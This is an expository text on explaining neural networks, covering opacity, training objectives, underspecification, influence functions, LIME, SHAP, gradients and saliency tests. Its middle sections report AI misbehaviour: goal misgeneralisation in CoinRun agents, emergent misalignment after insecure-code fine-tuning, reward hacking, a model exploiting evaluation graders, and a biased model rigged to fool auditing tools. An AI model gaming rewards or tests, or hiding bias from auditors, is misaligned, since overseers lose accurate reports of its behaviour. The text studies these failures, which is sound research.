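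Burrell (2016) attributes the opacity that remains when nothing is kept secret to a mismatch between optimisation in a huge number of dimensions and human-scale reasoning. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, considers only what stays opaque to skilled people with full access. She distinguishes functional transparency (knowing which algorithm a system carries out), structural transparency (knowing how the code carries out that algorithm) and run transparency (knowing what happened in one run on particular hardware and data). A person can have any of these without the others.

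Knowing that the network counts the switches is functional knowledge, and knowing which neurons represent the total and the excess is structural. Run transparency matters when inspecting the algorithm and the code would not reveal the cause of a problem. Creel mentions cosmic rays that flip bits in the computers of balloon-borne telescopes, and risk scores that inherit racial differences in whom the police arrest.

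Creel grants that anyone with a deep network's weights and an input can trace every neuron's response and so predict the output. But the trace does not show why the network classifies an image correctly or how much each neuron contributed, so the network lacks functional transparency. She also objects to calling a system transparent because someone can follow one input through it. In the counting network, for example, someone who traces only the case with the first switch up sees the excess neuron output zero and learns nothing about what that neuron is for.

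*On the opacity of deep neural networks* remarks that deep neural networks are, in a sense, not opaque at all. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, makes the same point in Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, where he prefers the image of a glass box: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." *Seeing without knowing* warns that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. A rule requiring every developer to publish its parameters would let people see the system without explaining how it works, and would leave out the training data, which developers of open-weight models often keep to themselves.

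Access to the parameters is still useful, mainly because it allows experiments. Forcing the excess neuron's output to zero makes the counting network give 2 instead of 0 when both switches are up, and leaves the other three cases unchanged. This experiment shows what the neuron is for without anyone reading a weight, and an outsider who can only flip the switches and watch the light cannot run it.

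## Explaining behaviour by the objective, the data and the training

A trained network may have a trillion parameters, but the instructions for producing it are short. They specify an architecture (how many neurons there are and how they connect), an objective, a rule for updating the parameters and a source of data. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects in photographs. Students learn to follow every line, yet Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they know can explain how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

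They attribute the difference to how far each can be compressed. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and any short list of Go rules leaves out much that would improve play. Recognising photographs is similar, because it mostly requires knowing particular facts about the world, for instance that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. Researchers could not easily shrink networks for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, which is more than the small digit classifier has.

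Lillicrap and Kording conclude that explanations of both brains and networks should start from the objective, the architecture and the learning rule. They also reject the comparison with gases that gave Roberts and Yaida hope. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life, and the weights of a trained network are more like brain cells than atoms.

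The argument works best for engineers, who can change the objective or the architecture and build something new. It works less well for someone who has to explain a single output. "We minimised the cross-entropy loss on past loans" is true of every decision the bank's model supports, so it doesn't explain why the model supported a refusal rather than an approval. The instructions also refer to the data without describing them, and Lillicrap and Kording concede that nobody could convey a huge set of labelled pictures in a way another person would understand. They leave open whether someone will find a compact, readable description of trained networks.

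### A prediction from next-token training

If the objective explains a system's behaviour, we should be able to use it to predict that behaviour before observing it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) did this for language models, which had been trained mostly on autoregression, the task of predicting each token from the ones before it, using text from the Internet.

Their main example is a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. Every coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so it should make no difference whether the decoded message is an ordinary sentence or nonsense. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would make a difference to a language model. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given the coded message follows this proportion:

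P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The factor P(message | answer) measures how well the coded message fits the answer, and P(answer) measures how common the answer is as a piece of text. With perfect knowledge of the cipher, the fit is zero for every wrong answer, so the product of the two factors is zero however common the answer is. But a network that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give some wrong answers a small positive fit. Suppose the correct answer has a fit of 0.8 and a wrong one has a fit of 0.1. If the wrong answer is 20 times as common, it has the larger product, by a ratio of 2 to 0.8. If the two are equally common, the correct answer has a much larger product. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the problem the model was trained on has this form, not that the model carries out this calculation.

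To test the prediction, they took 100 sentences from a news site and made less probable versions by swapping in unlikely words of the same length. They then shuffled the words in those versions to make very improbable strings. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. Its mistakes also fit the prediction. In one message it turned the invented name "Annathon" into "Annabeth" and "Copyright" into "Prophetic".

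How common a task was also affected accuracy. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. It translated 42% of sentences correctly into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% into an equally simple but rare variant. Trouble with spelling is unlikely to explain these results, even though the models process tokens instead of letters, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

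These numbers describe models from June 2023. McCoy and colleagues predicted that some cases would be harder than others, not that language models could never solve the hard ones. Their reason for testing improbable sentences came from the training objective. A tester who thought of the model as a kind of person would have had no reason to try them, because a person who can decode one message can normally decode any other.

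Later models are a harder test, because their developers no longer train them on prediction alone. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in 2024, to work through problems step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1's accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed, but it reopened when the tasks were harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with the same letter, o1 sorted them into alphabetical order better than into reverse order. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

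McCoy and colleagues read this as the joint effect of both kinds of training. That is plausible, but the explanation can now fit either result, because they could have credited reinforcement learning if the effect had vanished and can credit next-token prediction since it persisted. A sharper test would require predicting beforehand how much of the effect a given amount of reinforcement learning removes. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) begins to work out mathematically, in a simplified setting, what reinforcement learning adds.

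*A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5 on short programs that take two whole numbers between −20 and 20 as inputs. GPT-5 used more tokens when the form of the programs differed from what programmers usually write, and raising the token limit did not bring its accuracy up to the level it reached on the usual form. This support is indirect because the experiment varied the form of the question, not the probability of the answer.

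### Fifty networks with the same training

The prediction about ciphers concerned a tendency that next-token training should give any language model. Many other properties differ between models with the same objective and the same data. The two small networks for the staircase light, for example, agreed on every training case but disagreed on dimmers. D'Amour, Heller and about 40 others, most of them at Google, looked for the same kind of disagreement in systems of practical size. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), they call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out test data.

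One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give 0.2, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair and less than 5% with the second. Gradient descent still returns a single pair, and D'Amour and colleagues showed that the result depends on the value at which training started.

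The main experiment on images used 50 networks trained on ImageNet with the same architecture, data and settings. They differed only in the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the starting weights and other chance choices. On ordinary test images, the networks had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Larger networks that had first trained on 300 million other images did better overall, but their accuracy also varied much more on some of the distorted images than on the ordinary ones.

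The differences can matter to patients. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting weights of the last training stage. The copies differed more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. In ten copies of a model for skin conditions, accuracy varied more on some skin types than overall, though the evidence there was weaker and much of the variation could have been chance.

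They also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. One test measured whether a version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". Across many professions, the correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the version. A company that had trained a single version could not have worked out from its test accuracy how strong this correlation was.

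Underspecification differs from the asthma problem in the pneumonia data, where learning the misleading pattern improved a model's accuracy on those data. The data explain that problem well, but they are a poor explanation for differences between the BERT versions, which were all trained on the same data. Retraining with a few different seeds helps to distinguish the two cases. A flaw that appears every time probably comes from the data, the objective or the architecture. If it appears in only some runs, those three do not explain it, and the developer can look for a version without it or add data that rule it out.

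### Agents that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, the same ambiguity can produce an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. The agents received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places in the test levels, the agents generally ran past it to the end.

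During training, running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward, so the objective could not distinguish between them. The explanation "It wants the coin, because we rewarded it for the coin" therefore describes the objective accurately but wrongly predicts the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent remains capable in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. They contrast this with an agent that can no longer play competently in new levels and bumps into walls.

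A success rate can hide the problem if it isn't compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), researchers repeated the experiment, and their agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because the coin often lies in its path. The researchers think the small difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

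"Move right" is itself only a hypothesis, since behaviour is usually consistent with more than one reward. The agent might instead have been heading for the wall at the end. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The value function that had guided training gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. Inferring the agent's goal from those values would wrongly suggest that it was seeking the wall.

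In another test, an agent had learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. During training, the agent would have earned the same reward by following colour or shape. Whether choosing the gem was a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to find yellow objects or lines.

More varied training data help a good deal. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by another group, found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for agents to find coins elsewhere in the level too. The remedy is easy to apply once someone has noticed that "right" and "coin" coincide. This is obvious in a game, but a dataset of Internet text contains coincidences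 that nobody has listed.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Training data can also affect behaviour far outside its own subject. Betley and colleagues (2025) took language models that already behaved acceptably and fine-tuned them, or trained them further on a small, specialised dataset. It contained about 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that had a security hole the assistant did not mention. The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were harmful, while none of the original model's were. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*.

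*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up to the experiment, reports that the effect did not arise in controls where the training answers contained secure code, or insecure code that the conversation framed as educational. So neither programming nor the security holes alone can be the cause. The effect seems to depend on the assistant giving somebody bad code without a good reason.

A developer who looked only at the objective would have had little warning of this result. Fine-tuning made the insecure answers more probable, which was all the loss measured. Many changes to the parameters would have achieved that. Some would have affected only code, and others would have made the model more harmful in general, but the loss on the code examples does not distinguish between them. This resembles the case of the coin that always lay on the right, although a training example about database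 queries does not look much like one about how to treat people.

The size of the effect also varied. The follow-up, *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, names GPT-4o and one of the Qwen coding models as the most affected, and describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding a model's earlier safety training. If that is right, that earlier training is part of the explanation, and the same 6,000 examples could have quite different effects on a model with different earlier training.

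### When the system does maximise the score

A system can also misbehave because it is good at its objective. Suppose the pizza shop's courier software loses one point for every minute a customer waits, and the clock stops when the app marks the order as delivered. A policy that marks every order as delivered when the courier leaves the kitchen gets an excellent return while customers keep waiting. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The objective completely explains the behaviour, and the shop has to change how it measures waiting.

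Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by the training reward. An agent that runs past the coin scores badly on it, whereas a reward hacker scores well. A developer can therefore tell which failure has occurred by computing the training reward for the unwanted behaviour. More varied training would help with the coin but not with the shop, because marking orders early would earn a high return on every street in town.

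Evaluations can have the same problem as training. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that the model's measured ability depended on how the evaluators counted cheating. Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks, solves 40 honestly, passes another 20 by exploiting the program that marks them, and fails 40. Its success rate is 60% if the evaluators accept every pass and 40% if they treat cheating as failure. If they discard the attempts with cheating, it is 40 out of 80, or 50%. None of these is simply the true figure, because the model may or may not have been able to solve the tasks it cheated on.

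### Tracing an output to training examples

The explanations so far have used the training data as a whole, but someone may want to know which particular examples led to an output. The best-known method for this is *influence functions*, which estimate how the output would have differed if a given example had been missing from the training data.

For the three flats, refitting the line without one of them shows how much that flat affects a prediction. The flats have 1, 2 and 3 rooms and rent for 200, 300 and 500 euros respectively. The best line for all three predicts a rent of 633 euros for a four-room flat. Without the three-room flat, the line passes exactly through the other two points and predicts 500 euros. Including the three-room flat therefore raises the prediction by 133 euros.

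Retraining a large network once for each example is out of the question, so influence functions estimate the answer from the finished model. The calculation starts by giving the example slightly less weight in the loss, works out how fast the best parameters would shift, and then assumes that they would keep shifting at that rate until the example was gone:

change in output ≈ (1/n) × output gradient × inverse curvature × loss gradient of the example

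Here n is the number of training examples. The output gradient measures how the output responds to each parameter, and the loss gradient measures how the removed example pulled on the parameters. The curvature is how quickly the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters move. Where the curvature is low, a small pull can shift the parameters a long way.

For the three-room flat, this estimate is a drop of 22 euros, but the real drop is 133. The approximation fails because it relies on the line's error for this flat, and the flat influenced the line so strongly that the error is only 17 euros. With a thousand ordinary flats, no single one would affect the line this much, and the estimate would be close to the result of refitting.

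For a neural network, a table of the curvature needs one entry for every pair of parameters, which is already 6.3 billion for the small digit classifier, so researchers have to use a cruder approximation. The formula also assumes that training ended at a single best set of parameters, but in practice developers stop earlier, and many sets fit about equally well. A score from an influence function therefore estimates what removing an example would do near the finished model. It does not reliably predict the result of training from the beginning without that example.

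Even so, Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They found that influence was spread over many training texts, which is evidence against the idea that the models usually repeat a handful of memorised passages. In the larger models, the most influential texts tended to share an idea with the output, while in smaller ones they often shared only words. However, a training text's influence dropped almost to zero if it mentioned two key phrases in the opposite order from the output.

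A list of influential texts can help a developer who suspects that something specific in the data caused a behaviour, because she can remove those texts, retrain a small model and check. It is less useful to most other people. When influence is spread over thousands of texts, nobody can read them all, and an outsider cannot compute the influence scores without the training data.

### Whether some training opacity is permanent

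Better tools might reduce these difficulties, but in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) suspect that some will never go away. They focus on training itself, including whether and how fast it settles and what kind of solution it reaches. They think training shares three properties with complex systems in nature, such as the weather or an ecosystem.

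Training is sensitive to how it starts. Stein and Raidl illustrate this with a formula from population biology, in which a population of x, as a fraction of the maximum, becomes 4x(1 − x) in the next generation. After ten generations, a population that started at 0.51 is at 0.53, while one that started at 0.52 is at 0.996. For networks, they cite experiments in which researchers drew the starting weights from a wider or narrower range. One such change determined whether training succeeded, and another altered the error on test data by up to 12%. They think the exact starting weights matter less than the range, but the 50 networks of D'Amour and colleagues suggest that exact values can matter too, at least for pixelated images.

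During training, each weight's update depends on the gradient, which depends on all the weights and so changes with every update. For a network of realistic size, nobody has a workable formula for predicting the result. Researchers have to run the training and generalise from experiments, which have their usual weaknesses, including results that others can't reproduce.

Lastly, the result of training is sensitive to the data and their order. When a network was trained on circles, squares and equilateral triangles before more varied shapes, its performance depended on when the switch came. In an experiment by Koh and Liang (2017), changing a single training image too slightly for a person to see flipped a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

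Stein and Raidl conclude that removing these properties would fundamentally alter how such systems learn, so some of the opacity "may be irreducible". In their account, a developer, unlike a meteorologist, has a complete and exact description of the process, because the program is the process. But she cannot foresee its general course without running it.

A developer who could not foresee a result may still be able to explain it afterwards. If they have saved the seed, the data and the order of the data, they can often repeat the run and change one thing at a time. Gradient descent also need not be sensitive to where it starts. In the rent example, it reaches the same line from any starting point if the step size is suitable. Some differences between runs are also harmless, such as having the same neurons in a different order.

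People can also predict some results of training very well. *Scaling laws* are formulas that relate a model's loss to the number of its parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation. Suppose that three language models have losses of 4, 3 and 2.5, and that each used a hundred times as much computation as the one before. The gap between the loss and 2 halves at every step, so one would expect a fourth model, with another hundredfold increase, to reach 2.25. Developers make such forecasts with money at stake. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

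This counts as understanding something about training by Stein and Raidl's standard, which is to anticipate the outcome without calculating it in full. But it concerns an average over many examples, and an average can be stable even when the details vary, as with the 50 image networks. OpenAI likewise reported that some of GPT-4's abilities remained hard to predict. Stein and Raidl suggest that looking for the right level of detail, as scientists do with natural complex systems, may be promising.

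The developer of an inexpensive model can check directly which of its properties are predictable by training it fifty times and seeing what stays the same. Nobody will train the largest language models fifty times, so their developers have one finished model and a good forecast of its loss, but no direct way to tell which of its behaviours would have changed with a different random seed.

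## Explaining one output by its inputs

A refused loan applicant wants to know what in her application led to the refusal. Hearing how the bank trained its model would help her little. Several methods address her question without requiring anyone to interpret the parameters, so they can be used on networks of any size. Most of them produce an *attribution*, a score for each input variable that is meant to measure how much that variable contributed to this one output. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the output.

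All of these methods require someone to make choices, such as what to compare her application with. Different choices can give different explanations of the same refusal, even when every calculation is correct.

### LIME and the width of the neighbourhood

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, imitates the model near one input with a simpler model that people can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. To explain why a classifier called a film review negative, LIME makes thousands of copies of the review with random words missing and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the outputs, in which copies close to the original count for more:

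weight of a copy = e^(−(distance / width)²)

The weighted sum is limited to a few words, say ten, and their coefficients are the explanation. For photographs, the software greys out patches of similar pixels instead of removing words. For tables, it randomly changes the input variables.

The width determines how far from the original input the imitation has to be accurate. Suppose the pizza shop has replaced its formula with a network that adds 4 minutes per kilometre up to a river 5 km away and 10 minutes per kilometre beyond it. A customer lives 4 km from the shop. If the copies lie at 3, 4 and 5 km, the fitted line has a slope of 4 minutes per kilometre. If they lie at 0, 4 and 8 km and are weighted equally, the slope is 6.25, which is not the network's rate on either side of the river.

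The choice of pieces matters too. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", whose output no list of patches can explain because the colour is everywhere. They also admit that if the model bends sharply close to the input, there may be no faithful weighted sum. To check for this, they suggest measuring how badly the sum fits the copies and showing the user that number with the explanation. Because the copies are random, a second run can give a somewhat different answer. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking such uncertainty.

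LIME can still reveal problems that test accuracy hides. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right on 94% of the held-out posts, but the explanations gave weight to words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with religion. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing that word were about atheism. On ordinary web pages about these subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned data did worse on the held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Most of the non-experts in machine learning recruited online could pick the better version from the explanations.

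In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. All the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, though some of it may have come from looking at the same pictures twice.

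### Shapley values for two switches

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to input variables. The calculation starts from a *baseline*, an input that stands for having no information, and replaces its values with the actual ones, one at a time. Each variable is credited with the change in output that occurs when its turn comes. Since that change can depend on the order, the method averages over all possible orders:

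attribution of i = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [output with S and i − output with S]

Here M is the number of input variables, and the sum runs over every set S of variables that does not contain i. The factor in front is the share of orderings of the variables in which exactly those in S come before i.

Two alarms each have two switches. One rings if both of its switches are on, and the other rings if either is on. All four switches are on, so both alarms are ringing. The baseline is all four switches off.

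| | Alarm if both are on | Alarm if either is on |
|---|---|---|
| Change when switch 1 goes on first | 0 | 1 |
| Change when switch 1 goes on second | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution of switch 1 (the average) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Result of now turning switch 1 off | The alarm stops | The alarm keeps ringing |

Switch 2 also gets 0.5 in each case. The attributions are identical, but turning off one switch stops only the first alarm.

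Changing the baseline changes how much credit each switch gets. If switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off in the baseline, switch 2 gets all the credit for the first alarm, and neither switch gets any for the second. SHAP software normally averages over a set of background examples instead of using a single baseline. If all four switch settings are equally common in that set, each switch gets 0.375 for the first alarm and 0.125 for the second.

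The refused applicant has two missed payments and two open loans. Her log-odds of default are 0, which means a probability of 0.5, and the bank refuses anyone above 0.2. Here are three SHAP explanations of her case:

| Output and baseline | Missed payments | Open loans |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, compared with an applicant who has neither | 2 | 1 |
| Log-odds, compared with an average applicant (0.5 missed payments, 2 open loans) | 1.5 | 0 |
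| Decision (refuse = 1, lend = 0), compared with an applicant who has neither | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, her open loans get nothing because she has as many as the average applicant. In the third, they get nothing because two missed payments are enough for a refusal even without the loans, while two loans alone are not. An applicant who saw either row might conclude that closing a loan could not help her.

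The explanation also depends on what it means to leave a variable out. Suppose the rent model has the number of rooms entered twice, and the fitted model uses only the first column. A flat with three rooms costs 150 euros more than the average flat, which has two. If the software varies the two columns independently, it attributes all 150 euros to the first. If it instead infers the missing column from the known one, it attributes 75 euros to each. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in the second way, but they usually approximate them by treating the variables as independent.

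That approximation runs the model on combinations of input values that may never occur, such as a flat with one room and 75 square metres. The model's behaviour on such flats then affects the explanation of a real one.

The exact calculation quickly becomes too long as variables are added. Seven variables have 128 possible sets, and thirty have more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed KernelSHAP, which samples some of the sets and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, as LIME does. It weights the sampled sets so that the sum's coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

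### Gradients and integrated gradients

Anyone with access to a network's parameters can get an attribution much faster. Backpropagation can also compute a gradient for each input variable, which shows how the output responds to small changes in that variable. For a photograph, colouring each pixel by its gradient gives a saliency map like those of the Atari agents.

A plain gradient describes only very small changes. For an applicant with no open loans and ten missed payments, the loan model gives a default probability of 0.999. One missed payment more or less hardly affects that probability, so the gradient for missed payments is only about 0.0009, even though the missed payments are the whole reason the probability is high.

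*Integrated gradients* solves this by moving in a straight line from a baseline to the actual input and averaging the gradient along the way:

attribution of i = (input − baseline for i) × average gradient for i along the line

With a baseline of no missed payments, this applicant's attribution is 0.95, the full difference between the two probabilities. As with SHAP, the attributions always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output.

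The baseline for photographs is often a black image. A black pixel then always gets an attribution of zero, because the first factor in the formula is zero, even if the pixel is part of a crow that the model is classifying. With a white baseline, the crow's black feathers could get a nonzero attribution, but a swan's white feathers could not.

The two alarms show what each method measures. With 1 for on and 0 for off, the first alarm is x₁ × x₂ and the second is x₁ + x₂ − x₁ × x₂. When both switches are on, the plain gradient for each switch is 1 in the first alarm and 0 in the second. This correctly indicates whether turning one switch off changes the output. Integrated gradients, from a baseline of both switches off, gives each switch 0.5 in both alarms, as SHAP does.

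### Several true reasons for one refusal

A counterfactual explanation answers the applicant's practical question more directly. Her log-odds have to fall from 0 to below about −1.39, the equivalent of the bank's threshold of 0.2.

| Change to her application | Log-odds | Probability of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fewer missed payment | −1 | 0.27 | Refuse |
| Two fewer open loans | −1 | 0.27 | Refuse |
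| One fewer missed payment and one fewer open loan | −1.5 | 0.18 | Lend |
| Two fewer missed payments | −2 | 0.12 | Lend |

A bank could truthfully tell a rejected loan applicant either that she would have got the loan with two fewer missed payments, or that she would have got it with one fewer missed payment and one fewer existing loan. If the bank sends her only one of these explanations, it decides what she will think the problem was.

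Software usually makes that choice by looking for the smallest change, which requires a way to measure distance. Adding up the units of change gives a tie, at two each. Counting how many input variables change favours the two missed payments, while straight-line distance favours the mixed change, at 1.41 against 2. None of these measures reflects what the applicant can do. She can pay off a loan this month, but a missed payment may stay on her record for years.

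Counterfactuals also hold only while the model and the threshold stay the same. If the bank lowers its threshold to 0.1 while she is repaying her loan, neither change will be enough. For an image network, the nearest image that the network classifies differently may look identical to a person, so the explanation would be true but useless.

Schuster and Boge (2025) note in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that such what-if answers can provide causal information where they correspond to real interventions. What-if answers about the bank's decision do, because entering different numbers changes the output. But they don't show whether the applicant would become more likely to repay.

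### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

The quality of a saliency map is hard to judge by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, until no learned weights remained. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal as the weights are replaced.

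Maps made from plain gradients changed when layers were randomised, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer of the network. But maps from *guided backpropagation*, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the ReLUs, stayed the same however many layers were random. A developer relying on them to debug a network would see the same sensible picture whether or not the network worked.

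The results for integrated gradients were mixed. In the map for a photograph of a bird, people could still make out the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative scores disappeared almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because the formula multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, which is the image itself when the baseline is black.

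The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled a 7. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but learned nothing useful. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, and so did integrated gradients if one ignored the signs. The maps that failed the tests resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without training or a network.

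*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result depends on the task. In its experiments, which used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified version of the test. When a picture contains one object on an empty background, even a random network may produce a map of that object, because there is nothing else to highlight. The objection weakens the case against guided backpropagation but not the reason for testing. Developers of new methods now run the test on their own maps, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it shows that a map meets the minimum requirement of depending on the network's weights.

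### A racist model that looked fair

Faulty explanations can also be deliberate. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagined a company that wants to use a biased model but has to let regulators examine it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods run the model on altered inputs, which look different from real ones, so the company can train a detector to tell them apart. The system then uses the biased model for inputs that look real and switches to a harmless one for those that look altered.

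The researchers built such systems for three datasets: 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German borrowers. The biased models used only race or, for the borrowers, only gender. For the defendants and the communities, the harmless model used a decoy, an invented variable unrelated to race.

LIME ranked the decoy first for every defendant and community in the test data. In one example, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0 and the decoy's from 0 to 0.42. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. Race was no longer ranked first for 84% of the defendants with one decoy, and for 67% with two. Slack and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to SHAP's rule that attributions must add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread credit over several variables. The models built to fool SHAP also agreed with the biased model on only 91% of the defendants,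 while those built to fool LIME agreed with it on all of them.

Changing the settings did not help much. LIME was fooled equally well across a wide range of neighbourhood widths, as was SHAP with 5, 10 or 15 groups of background examples. Researchers are still looking for defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) is a recent attempt. Counting decisions by race would be easier for a regulator, and would have exposed the system because it still decided by race on real records.

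### Disagreement between methods

Most developers don't want to deceive anyone, but they still have to decide which method to believe. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

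The researchers then measured disagreement between LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. One model was a neural network that predicted COMPAS's risk category from seven facts about a defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of those facts were negatively correlated for some defendants. On news sentences, most pairs agreed on both the word and its rank for fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME's and KernelSHAP's rankings of patches largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

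Some of this disagreement is to be expected. In the tables, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with the product of gradient and input, but the two groups disagreed with each other. The first group measures the effect of a small change, while the second divides up a total. The example of the two alarms shows how much the results can differ.

That would not matter if practitioners picked the method that fits their question. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another 25 people, about half of them academics. Participants who preferred one explanation often cited the method's theory or how recent it was, and nearly as often said the result matched their intuition. Fourteen of them had met such disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict,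 and only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. Going by intuition is especially risky because people use these methods to find out whether a model has learned something they did not expect, such as snow.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so that a developer can decide how much disagreement to accept. That would help the developer, but SHAP and integrated gradients already agree perfectly about the two alarms, and nobody can tell from that agreement which switch to turn off.

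### A proof about what attributions leave out

The alarms are a small example of a general result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average baseline output. It is *linear* if, in a model that adds up separate effects, each variable's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

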